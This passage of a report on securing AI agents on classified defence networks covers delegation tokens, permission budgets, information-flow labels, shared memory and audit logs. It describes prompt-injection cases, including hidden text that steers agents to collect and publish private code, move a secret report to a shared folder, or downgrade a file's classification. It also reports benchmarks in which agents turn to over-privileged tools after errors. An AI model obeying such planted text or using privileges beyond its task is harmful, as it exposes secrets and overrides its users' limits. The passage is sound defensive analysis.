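Suppose the agent that can only list and read issues starts a sub-agent to read issue 212 and label it urgent if it describes a security flaw. The sub-agent needs permission to read the issue and to add a label, but the parent can grant only the first because it doesn't have the second. The parent can also limit that permission to issue 212. If the label matters, the agent has to ask the programmer for permission to add it. Likewise, a planning agent that can read only fuel and transport files can't create a sub-agent that reads the folder on a coming raid.

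A type of token called a macaroon can enforce the narrowing without requiring trust in the agents. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's text. To add a restriction, the parent computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and gives the sub-agent only the new code. Nobody can reverse the computation, so the sub-agent can't recover the old code and remove the restriction. The server has the original key, so it can repeat the calculation to check the result. This prevents a sub-agent from widening its own authority, but somebody still has to choose the right restriction.

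Revoking a parent agent's delegation should also revoke those of its sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent has changed plan, and that a saved result can remain available after the right to read its source has ended. Where two parents share a sub-agent, a design called VERA lets the sub-agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authorization remains.

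### Leases and budgets for tasks that change

After the summary, the programmer may ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A token with two read permissions doesn't allow this. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but Parkinson and colleagues cite a developer's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of such requests, which suggests little scrutiny.

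Under a proposal called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can get more for a limited time. The agent's owner sets the maximum permissions it can have, and the organisation forbids certain combinations outright. For example, no session may combine text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to publish or change things.

Borrowed permissions cost points from a budget for every minute the agent holds them. If *w* is the power of a permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), the rate is:

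cost per minute = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when an agent keeps asking. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three elements. It is 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

The agent fixing the build has already read public issues, which are untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. An agent that held both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 points. One that read the code for six minutes, requested write access after diagnosing the fault, and returned both permissions six minutes later would use 93, including a small addition for the second request.

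Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which hidden text tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes. The rule against combinations blocks publication, but the budget only slows the reading. The team chose these numbers to illustrate the design, so they are not test results. For secrets, eight repositories in a quarter of an hour would be a serious loss, and the team concedes that a disclosure can take seconds. If an agency can't risk losing something even once, it needs to refuse the agent access outright or require a person's approval for each use.

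The idea of giving an agent an access budget comes partly from work on classified information. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested that intelligence agencies price access in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a secret clearance see one document on a screen for a day. Researchers later worried that employees would find such budgets tiresome or would rush to spend them before they expired. An agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, but it has no reason to fear an audit, so the budget works only if software outside the model enforces it.

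### Agents that reach for the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents limit the privileges they use when they have a choice, in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario offers six simulated tools that can all complete the task, three with ordinary privileges and three with excessive ones. One task is to change an employee's manager in the personnel system. A tool with ordinary privileges does this through the normal workflow, while one with excessive privileges writes directly to the database and bypasses the workflow's checks and logs.

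The ordinary tools return a temporary error on their first use. An agent has five turns, and it fails the test if it uses an excessive tool before it has tried every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed most often, at 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10 per cent.

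Errors caused most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose an excessive tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Several models did worse on infrastructure tasks, such as repairing servers. DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 46.4 per cent of these, compared with about 32 per cent overall. Army Cyber Command is building agents for network work, where errors are common and powerful tools are readily available.

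Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of tools with excessive privileges. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on another test fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privilege worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of them to about 27 per cent.

In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool, told the model to use the least privilege it could, or did both.

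They also found that the original measure does not count cases where an agent tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses an excessive one, even though any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. They therefore counted every use of an excessive tool and every task completed without one.

| Model | Used an excessive tool: no help → label and instruction | Finished without one: no help → label and instruction |
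|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly made the models try the ordinary tools first and escalate later. For DeepSeek, labels raised the share of tasks in which the model eventually used an excessive tool from 62.9 to 71.3 per cent. Combining labels with the instruction worked better for most models, though GPT-5.2 and Claude finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone.

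After three errors, Claude usually stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, which lowers Claude's completion rate, but a security officer might prefer it to any other result in the table.

These percentages depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9 per cent of scenarios in the original study and 12.9 per cent in the follow-up, where it often called tools that did not exist. The scenarios are simulations, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer their developers' newest models. But no model in the follow-up avoided excessive tools entirely, even when every tool was labelled and the model was told to avoid excessive ones. An administrator who doesn't want an agent to use a tool therefore has to remove the agent's access to it.

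### Predicting permissions from the request

Limiting an agent to the tools each task needs requires a way to identify those tools from the request. Noyan tested this on 600 office tasks that a language model generated for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the smallest set of permissions, out of 15, that would complete it. Four permissions count triple because of their risk, eight count double and three count once, so an agent with all 15 scores 31.

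Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut the average score on 100 test tasks from 31 to 22.35 (27.9 per cent). Noyan then added a classifier that reads the request and predicts the permissions it needs, which cut the score to 4.85 (84.4 per cent below the original 31). About a ninth of that remainder was still unnecessary. The classifier has only 355 million parameters, so an agency could run it inside a closed network.

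The 84.4 per cent includes permissions that the agent needed. In 23 per cent of the test tasks, the combined system withheld at least one of them, and the agent would have had to ask for it or fail. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission in 11 per cent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent. The small classifier's figures at the same settings were 21 and 23 per cent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have an average precision of at least 90 per cent, meaning that the task needs at least nine in ten of the permissions granted. None of the configurations met both conditions.

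False denials add up on a large platform. GenAI.mil recorded about 180,000 sessions a week in April. If each session were one task and 23 per cent of tasks lost a needed permission, staff would face about 41,000 false denials a week. That would put pressure on administrators to loosen the limits, and some staff might turn to personal accounts.

The real rate could be higher, because military requests are often vague. Each of Noyan's tasks has one agreed set of minimum permissions, and an independent expert's labels matched the originals almost perfectly, but the study did not separately test ambiguous requests. An order to "find out why the convoy is late" might require one message log, or it might require weather reports, fuel records and a maintenance file in another command, so nobody can list the right permissions until the agent has started looking.

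The agent could start such a task with read-only access to a few likely sources. Once the agent finds where the answer is, the system can issue a second, narrower grant. This takes longer, and whoever approves the second grant has to understand why the agent is requesting it.

All of Noyan's tasks were also legitimate. The classifier relies on the wording of the request, so someone who can influence that wording can obtain extra permissions. For example, a careful insider who wanted to learn about the raid would phrase his request as a question about fuel.

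### Harmless permissions that combine

Most access reviews consider one permission at a time, checking whether the agent should have it. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) identifies two ways such a review can approve a dangerous set-up.

An agent can have more reach than its own permissions suggest, through either gatekeeping or composition. In gatekeeping, an agent that handles access requests may be unable to open any file in a compartment, so a reviewer sees nothing to worry about. But if the agent can approve requests, it can open the compartment to someone else. In composition, one agent's reach depends on the agents it can influence. For example, a supply agent can write to a shared status folder, and an operations agent reads that folder and can change flight schedules. Each agent's permissions look reasonable, but the supply agent may be able to move aircraft by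 putting a false entry in the folder.

Parisel's method draws a map of these influences. It links one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided the link spans a large enough distance in the organisation. The distance between two resources *a* and *b* is:

d(*a*, *b*) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F ranges from 1 for ordinary material to 2 for the most sensitive. Two ordinary folders in the same office, which is at depth 2, are 1/32 apart. Two ordinary folders in different directorates are 1/2 apart, because the smallest part that contains both is the whole organisation. That distance rises to 1 if either folder holds the most sensitive material.

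For the supply and operations agents, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the supply agent can write and anything the operations agent can read. If the operations agent can also read raid plans, the result is 1. A security office with a threshold of 0.5 would then draw an arrow from the supply agent to the operations agent and count the operations agent's powers as part of the supply agent's reach.

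An arrow on the map shows possible influence, and Parisel is clear that it doesn't prove the supply agent could steer the other agent. Treating every message link as two-way influence is cautious, but on a busy network it could produce more arrows than anyone can investigate. The formula also ignores what an agent does to a resource, so two actions on the same folder are zero distance apart even if one reads and the other deletes. The map therefore seems more useful for deciding which pairs of agents to examine than for deciding what to forbid.

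Rules against particular combinations of permissions are easier to enforce, but Noyan found that they can block a lot of legitimate work. One such rule removes an agent's ability to contact outside web services if the agent can also read uploaded files. When the classifier did not narrow permissions first, Noyan's rules blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both forbidden permissions, and the agent had the second only because it came with the department's standard set. A rule that acts only when an agent tries to use both could avoid this, but Noyan has not tested one.

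### Authority that lapses with its evidence

An agent's permissions can become wrong after an official grants them, even if nobody changes a rule. Shajari proposes what he calls assurance-conditioned authorization, which ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. Software records which tests and conditions support each of the agent's powers. When a test or condition stops applying, the agent loses the powers that depended on it, and it can regain them once there is new evidence.

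The scheme distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the agent's current use. A test of a translation agent on Russian documents may have been sound, but it is very weak evidence of how well the agent will translate captured documents in Korean. Similarly, once a vendor's new model version is installed on the air-gapped network, tests of the old version may no longer justify letting the agent send messages. The agent could be limited to writing drafts until someone repeats the tests on the new version.

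Actions waiting in a queue are a particular problem because an agent's authority can change after they are approved. In Shajari's example from share trading, an agent receives approval for an order while its authority is at version 41. While the order is queued, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which moves the agent's authority to version 42. A system that checked only at the time of approval would still place the order. Shajari's design compares the version numbers just before the trade, rejects the order because they differ, and requires a fresh approval. On a military network, the queued item could be a message to an allied headquarters.

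Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, so there is no evidence yet from a working organisation. The design also depends on someone listing the evidence that supports each of an agent's powers. If the list omits the language of the documents, the translation agent keeps its powers even when that language changes. In war, conditions are most likely to depart from the tests during a crisis, when commanders most want the agent to keep working. They would need a way to override the reduction in its powers and a record of who did so.

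A scheme like Shajari's could add a continuing check beneath a platform's authorization to operate.

### The Pentagon's zero-trust programme

Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that a user or program doesn't get access to resources just by being on the network. The system checks the identity, device and circumstances behind each request for a resource. The older approach was to guard the perimeter and trust anyone inside it, including Chelsea Manning, who leaked classified documents in 2010.

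The Defense Department published its Zero Trust Strategy in November 2022. The programme consists of 152 activities, and the department's components are supposed to complete 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of September 2027. The activities include making inventories of users and devices, granting the least access necessary, labelling data, and monitoring behaviour.

The programme also covers devices, services and other software with a digital identity, which the department calls non-person entities. The department's zero-trust reference architecture applies access rules to them as well as to people, and the department can already issue them certificates. An AI agent could therefore receive its own identity under the existing rules.

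A certificate of this kind is only half of the third arrangement. It can establish that a request came from a certain agent, but it doesn't record which officer the agent is serving, for what task, or how much of her authority it has. Ordinary services don't need this information because they do much the same thing every day. The strategy dates from the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it treats AI mainly as a tool for analysing security data and speeding up responses. Noyan similarly criticises the standard US government guidance on zero trust for providing no threat model for AI agents.

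Behaviour monitoring may also need to change for agents. It flags departures from a normal pattern, such as a clerk suddenly downloading files at three in the morning. An agent that chooses its own steps may have no normal pattern, and it may work at that hour because someone told it to. Comparing the agent's actions with the task in its delegation would be a better test, but the monitoring software must be able to read the delegation.

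It is not clear from public descriptions of GenAI.mil whether its agents use their users' logins, shared accounts or their own identities. Even less is public about how agents are identified on SIPRNet and JWICS.

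## Keeping classification levels and need-to-know apart inside an agent

Permissions control which files an agent can open. Once the agent opens a file, its text is in the model's context along with everything else from the session, and the agent can repeat it in any message it sends. The US armed forces faced this problem in the 1960s, when people with different clearances began sharing computers.

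### No reading up, no writing down

D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published the standard rules in 1973. *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (2020) describes their model as dividing a system into subjects, which act (such as a running program), and objects, which hold information (such as a file). Each subject has a clearance, each object has a classification, and both can also have categories, which correspond to compartments.

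*FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) gives the two main rules:

- A subject can't read an object classified above the subject's clearance.
- A subject can't write to an object classified below the subject's clearance.

The second rule exists because a program may do things its user never intended, though it also stops a general from writing an unclassified memo. A malicious program running with the general's permissions could copy a secret plan into a public file, and the first rule would not prevent this because the general is allowed to read the plan. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a document poses the same danger.

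The general can still write the memo by signing in at a lower level. In the FreeBSD example, an employee called John has an extra login, John.Sales. While he is using it, neither he nor any malicious software he runs can open his more confidential files.

Bell-LaPadula's rules are mandatory, so users and programs can't switch them off. Partly for this reason, *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses Bell-LaPadula as its main rule. It rejects role-based access control as the main rule because roles don't account for how sensitive the data is.

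Dorothy Denning generalised the idea in 1976 with a lattice of labels. For classified material, a label consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label is at or above another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Information may flow only to a label at or above its own. Some labels are not comparable. For example, an officer with a top-secret clearance but no access to compartment A can't read a secret file in A.

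In a lattice, any two labels have a lowest label that is at or above both, called their join:

(L₁, C₁) ⊔ (L₂, C₂) = (higher of L₁ and L₂, C₁ ∪ C₂)

Anything derived from two sources takes the join of their labels.

### Two secret files in one context

Suppose compartment A protects a human source in a foreign shipyard, and compartment B protects intercepted radio traffic. An analyst admitted to both asks her agent when a submarine will leave port. The agent reads a Secret report in A that repairs will finish on the 12th, and a Secret intercept in B in which the port orders tugs for the 14th. Its context now has the label (Secret, {A, B}), so its answer may go only to people admitted to both compartments.

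*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's system for applying such labels to agents. In one version, an item's label lists the people who may read it, and the join keeps only the people on both lists, which gives the same result. If Ali, Brook and Chen may read the first file, and Brook, Chen and Diaz may read the second, only Brook and Chen may read an answer that draws on both.

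Ali then asks for the repair date, which comes entirely from the file in A. The analyst could tell him without breaking any rule, but it is harder to show that her agent could do the same. An ordinary program keeps the two files in separate variables, so software can trace which one produced a line of output. A model computes each word from its whole context, so the file in B may have affected which facts it mentions or how confidently it states them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, one has to assume a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. The safe course is to open a new session that reads only the file in A.

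Researchers are looking for less drastic methods. Costa and colleagues cite one that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from only those messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Such labels would be awkward for compartments, because an official would have to decide how much of a secret someone outside the compartment may have.

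### How a session's label rises

A context's label can rise during a session but never fall. On a hypothetical secret network with 2,000 staff, each compartment admits one person in ten, independently of the others.

| Time | What the agent reads | Label of its context | Staff who may receive its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Phone directory | Unclassified | 2,000 |
| 09:30 | Fuel report | Secret | 2,000 |
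| 10:15 | File in compartment A | Secret, A | 200 |
| 11:00 | File in compartment B | Secret, A and B | 20 |
| 14:00 | File in compartment C | Secret, A, B and C | 2 |

At three o'clock the analyst asks the agent to book a car. The booking involves no secrets, but the rule blocks it because the motor pool's clerk isn't one of the two people. Real compartments overlap more than in this example, so the numbers would fall more slowly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, similarly warn that a context's label "can quickly become too restrictive". Even with only three labels, as in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), reading one sensitive record is enough to restrict everything the agent later derives from its context.

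Clearing the context resets the label. The analyst could book the car in a fresh session, but the agent would lose its work on the submarine and have to reread the files when she returned to that task. Any notes it carried over would have to keep their old label.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a compromise in which the system stores the result of each request with its label, and the model that plans the next request sees only a description of what is stored. A later step can fetch the result, and the label comes with it. With label rules on, later requests retrieved a needed result 89.9 per cent of the time when it was available. On a classified network, though, the description may itself be secret. For example, "report from shipyard source, March" reveals that there is a source.

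The alternative is a trusted step that lowers the label, which computer scientists call declassification. For example, a person could read the car booking and confirm that it contains nothing restricted. The reviewer must be admitted to all three compartments, so only two people in the example could review it. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent request a lower label for a whole piece of data, but left this out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They ask a person to approve individual actions instead.

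FIDES can also relax a restriction when an answer has a very limited form. A second model reads the restricted text and may return only yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. This works well against hidden instructions, because an attacker can't put a command in such an answer. It is less suited to protecting secrets, because even a one-bit answer to "Is the raid on Thursday?" may be all an enemy needs. Answers can also be combined to reveal more. Nine yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any day of the year, because their answers can distinguish 2⁹, or 512, possibilities.

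### Four places to enforce the rule

| Place | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent opening files its user may not read | The agent passing permitted files to someone else |
| Separate agent for each compartment | Mixing of compartments inside one agent | People combining the agents' answers |
| Labelled context | Sending text to anyone not cleared for all its sources | Hints in the agent's choice of actions |
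| Output | Recognisable secrets in a message | Paraphrases, and facts spread over several messages |

Filtering at retrieval is the simplest approach and probably the most common. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets* (German, 2026) describes an analyst working on Iraq whose assistant searches a library containing only documents for her work. The system gives what it finds to a commercial model that was not trained on those documents. If she asks about Chinese military technology, the search finds nothing. Every design needs this filtering, but it doesn't control where the assistant sends the Iraq documents.

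Running a separate agent for each compartment is the AI equivalent of John's extra login. This setup is easy to inspect because an official only has to check which libraries each agent can reach. But neither agent can connect the repair date with the tugs, and making such connections is a large part of an analyst's job. If a third agent collects both answers, its context takes the combined label and the problem returns.

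Information-flow control labels the agent's context and checks each action against the label. If a tool result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. As in CaMeL, the model can pass the variable to a tool or to a second model without reading it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks whether the recipients may see the data.

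*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) builds a similar rule into a programming language. The agent's main model receives only a redacted placeholder for a classified file. It can have a trusted model summarise the file into another classified file, and the user sees the real text through a separate channel. An agency could use this design to have a model organise tasks involving a compartment even if that model is approved only for general secret work.

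FIDES tracks data, but not what someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the analyst tells the agent to book an air crew if the file in B mentions a departure, the booking clerk may learn from the booking that the file mentions one, even though the booking quotes nothing from it. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this completely would be too restrictive, because the agent could use hardly any tools with effects at a lower level after reading secret data. SPA does track such conditions, so an action that depends on a secret gets the secret's label.

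Output checks are a last resort. A filter can look for classification markings, code names or copied paragraphs, but a model may remove all of them when it paraphrases, so checking labels is more reliable than checking words. SPA replaces a restricted item in an answer with a redaction mark and shows the user the rest.

### What the rules cost in completed work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's everyday tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

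| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

After Costa and colleagues removed results that the benchmark had misjudged, no attacks succeeded against agents with label rules, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. FIDES did worst on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and the model had trouble using the variables. Its completion rate on those tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent with o1, a stronger model.

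These figures mostly measure protection against hidden instructions. FIDES labels data for both secrecy and trustworthiness, but in the tests it hid data only when it was untrusted. SPA's label rules cut completion from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on single requests and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on linked ones, mainly by rejecting plans that used untrusted data in important actions. Neither experiment shows how much compartments alone would reduce the work an agent completes.

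Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons also make the ordinary agent look better than it is, because in practice a person has to approve its important actions. They counted the approvals needed across the tasks each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, the agent with labels added needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Completion rates were similar.

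Their own agent, Prudentia, goes further by giving the model the rules and labels so it can plan around them. It completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent. Labels could therefore save staff time on a classified network, where someone may have to approve every outgoing message anyway.

### Facts that are more sensitive together

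A conclusion drawn from unclassified facts may be classified, even though the join of their labels is unclassified. In January 2018, observers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, although no single soldier's run had revealed much.

US classification rules call this compilation. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. The lattice can therefore be too strict, as with the submarine's repair date, which came from one file, or too lax, as with a secret that appears only when harmless facts are combined.

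*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this with scenarios that divide the clues to a private fact among several agents, so that none of them can reveal it alone. An adversary questions the agents and combines their answers. One defence, in which each agent considers what the questioner may be trying to learn, reduced leaks but noticeably hurt legitimate work. Letting the agents consult one another better balanced preventing leaks with allowing legitimate work. But if the agents were in different compartments, consulting one another could itself leak information.

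An agent's queries can also reveal secrets. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that combine private company documents with web searches. Six open models often leaked company information through their queries, and training them only to do better research increased the leakage. The researchers reduced it by penalising a model during training whenever a simulated observer could infer private facts from its queries. A closed network prevents web searches, but an agent working in compartment A may still query an index that other people administer. Those people could see from their logs that somebody is interested in one shipyard and the week of the 12th.

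*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on privacy, finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against this kind of leak. A better control would record what each person has already received, and Zhou and Zhang describe one system, GAAP, that keeps this record across tasks. Someone would still have to decide which combinations of facts are dangerous. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so officials can list only the combinations they already worry about.

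### Shared memory and search indexes

Agents that serve many people often share a search index or a store of notes. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. This ranking does not account for permission, so unless the software also checks who is asking, a clerk's question about fuel may return a paragraph from the raid plan because it mentions fuel.

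*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial memory service called MemClaw with four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. The service returned the secret in 72 of the 164 searches by agents not entitled to it (44 per cent). It also failed to return the secret in four of the 28 searches by agents who were entitled to it.

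A second experiment on the same service produced no leaks between groups in 80 searches, so the 44 per cent figure is not a general rate. The tests used a credential valid for the customer's whole account, so only a filter kept the groups apart. Three of the five researchers work for the company behind the service, which makes the poor result more credible.

They also found a programming error. An agent could fetch another group's entry if it knew the entry's identification number, because the software checked only which customer owned the entry. The company fixed the error the next day, after which all 36 repeat attempts failed. Testing only the search function would not have revealed the error.

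Known fixes for leaks between users are fairly simple. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which any one of three measures blocked them: splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership before the text reached the model. *AIM* (2026) applies its access rule inside the index, so a search can't return another user's private entries, but this protects only entries marked as private.

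Leaks can happen without an attacker. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites research in which ordinary use alone exposed one user's information to another. On a classified network, an agent might save a note that the submarine leaves on the 14th, then show it the next day to a colleague admitted only to A. The note needs the label of everything in the agent's context when it was written.

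An agent's notes can also outlast its user's access. If an analyst leaves compartment B, she must also lose access to her agent's notes from B. *GateMem* (2026) tested memory systems on 91 long scenarios with several users, checking whether each system was useful, respected access limits and forgot information on request. Systems traded one of these off against another, and the researchers judged them far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions.

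### Secrets in a model's weights

The methods so far assume that restricted information is in a file or note, which software can withhold from a reader. But training puts information into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No group of weights corresponds to one document, so software can't remove that document's information when an uncleared person asks a question.

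In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models on classified networks could read such data but not learn from it. The department would keep ownership of the data, company employees would need clearances to see it, and the first tests would use unclassified material. One risk, according to the report as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, is that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. None of the accounts from The Decoder, beSpacific and Engadget (*The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*) indicates that training had begun.

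Those arrangements would limit what the companies learn, but they wouldn't separate one military user from another. By Denning's rule, a trained model takes the join of the labels of everything in its training data, so a model trained on data from ten compartments could be used only by people admitted to all ten. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, says that if every analyst's assistant knew an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond's company prepares documents for the retrieval systems that compete with this approach, but his conclusion follows from Denning's rule.

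German's claim that the right prompts could reveal any confidential file used in training goes further than the published research. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. In 2023, some of the same researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. These studies show that models memorise some documents, and that training a model to behave well doesn't reliably hide them. They don't show that every document is recoverable, and neither involved a model trained on classified files.

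Security officers would have to assume that any report used to train a model might be recoverable from it, since they couldn't prove otherwise. They would also have trouble correcting mistakes. An administrator can delete a report filed in the wrong library in minutes, but reliably removing one from a model may require retraining the model.

Training a separate model for each group of readers would restore the boundaries. But ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations, and training and updating models for even the few dozen that people actually hold would be expensive. A more practical option is to train only on material that every user of a network may read, such as its jargon, report formats and general doctrine, and leave compartmented facts to retrieval. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst also quoted by German, calls the choice a Catch-22, because a model trained on too little can't do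 its job. Retrieval weakens that objection, but it won't give a model the familiarity with a subject that comes from training on thousands of reports.

### When a machine writes the labels

Every control on labelled data depends on correct labels, and the Pentagon plans to have AI help produce them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes the pilot that Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered in October. The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it will use.

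The department has good reason to try, given the problems with the existing system. Besides the errors and over-classification, the Air Force's notice reports a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Too many restrictions also make agents less useful. If 2 per cent of files carry an unnecessary compartment, an agent that reads 50 files has a 64 per cent chance of picking up at least one unnecessary restriction (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), which then applies to the whole session.

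Labels that are too low are more dangerous, because the other controls will release the secret even when they work correctly. If ACME processed the whole backlog and labeled one page in a thousand too low, 140,000 pages would be affected. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human mistakes, but that AI could also misclassify information faster. He added that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified items. A tool that checks one document at a time would not detect this kind of compilation.

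ACME would also need unusually wide access, because its models must be able to read files from every compartment to label them. By the lattice rule, its context therefore belongs at the top of the lattice, yet people with far less access must be able to see the labels it produces. ACME would in effect be a trusted downgrading step for the whole department. This would also make it worth attacking. A sentence hidden in a captured document might cause the model to give the file a lower label, and an attacker could then read the file without breaking into anything.

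One precaution would be to let the software raise a label by itself but require an official to approve any reduction. Mistakes would then tend to cause delay instead of disclosure, though this would do little to reduce over-classification. Recording whether a person or a machine chose each label would also help officials find and recheck the affected files after discovering a fault. Girrens and Wang leave the effect of wrongly set policies on their system to future work, so there is little evidence yet on how well information-flow control works when labels are wrong.

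The pilot will be hard to grade because, by the Air Force's own account, officials make many errors and classify too much. If ACME were graded against the labels those officials chose, it could score 100 per cent by repeating their mistakes. A better test would have several experienced officials label the same sample independently and settle their disagreements before anyone looked at ACME's labels. The sample would need many groups of documents that are harmless individually but secret when combined.

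## Logs, attribution and human review

Permissions and labels limit an agent before it acts, but some harmful actions will still get through because a label was wrong, a permission was too broad, or a model followed an instruction in a captured letter. People then need records to notice the harm, work out what happened and repair the damage.

| Term | What it means | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
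| Logging | Software records events as they occur | What happened? |
| Monitoring | Software or people watch events for signs of trouble | Is something going wrong now? |
| Audit | People compare the records with the rules afterwards | Did everyone follow the rules? |
| Attribution | Investigators trace an action to its cause | Who or what was responsible? |

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the responders did not understand the agents' messages.

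### What one record must hold

In an earlier example, a major asked her agent to summarise captured letters, and a sentence in one of them led the model to move a report into a shared folder. A full record of that action might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position in the log | Record 417 of session 8841, at 09:42:07 on 12 March |
| Requesting person | Major Tran, signed in with her card |
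| Agent | Letter summariser, version 6, with no parent agent |
| Model | Vendor's name, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | Builder's instructions, version 6; user's request: "Summarise these letters" |
| Data read so far | Letters 1 to 114 (Secret, untrusted source); report R-220 (Secret, compartment A) |
| Tool call | Move file |
| Arguments | File R-220; destination: shared folder "Common" |
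| Authority | Delegation from Major Tran to read and move her files until noon |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Completed; 640 people can now open the report |

An investigator can see that the request did not include moving a file. The agent had just read letter 114, so she opens that letter and finds the hidden sentence.

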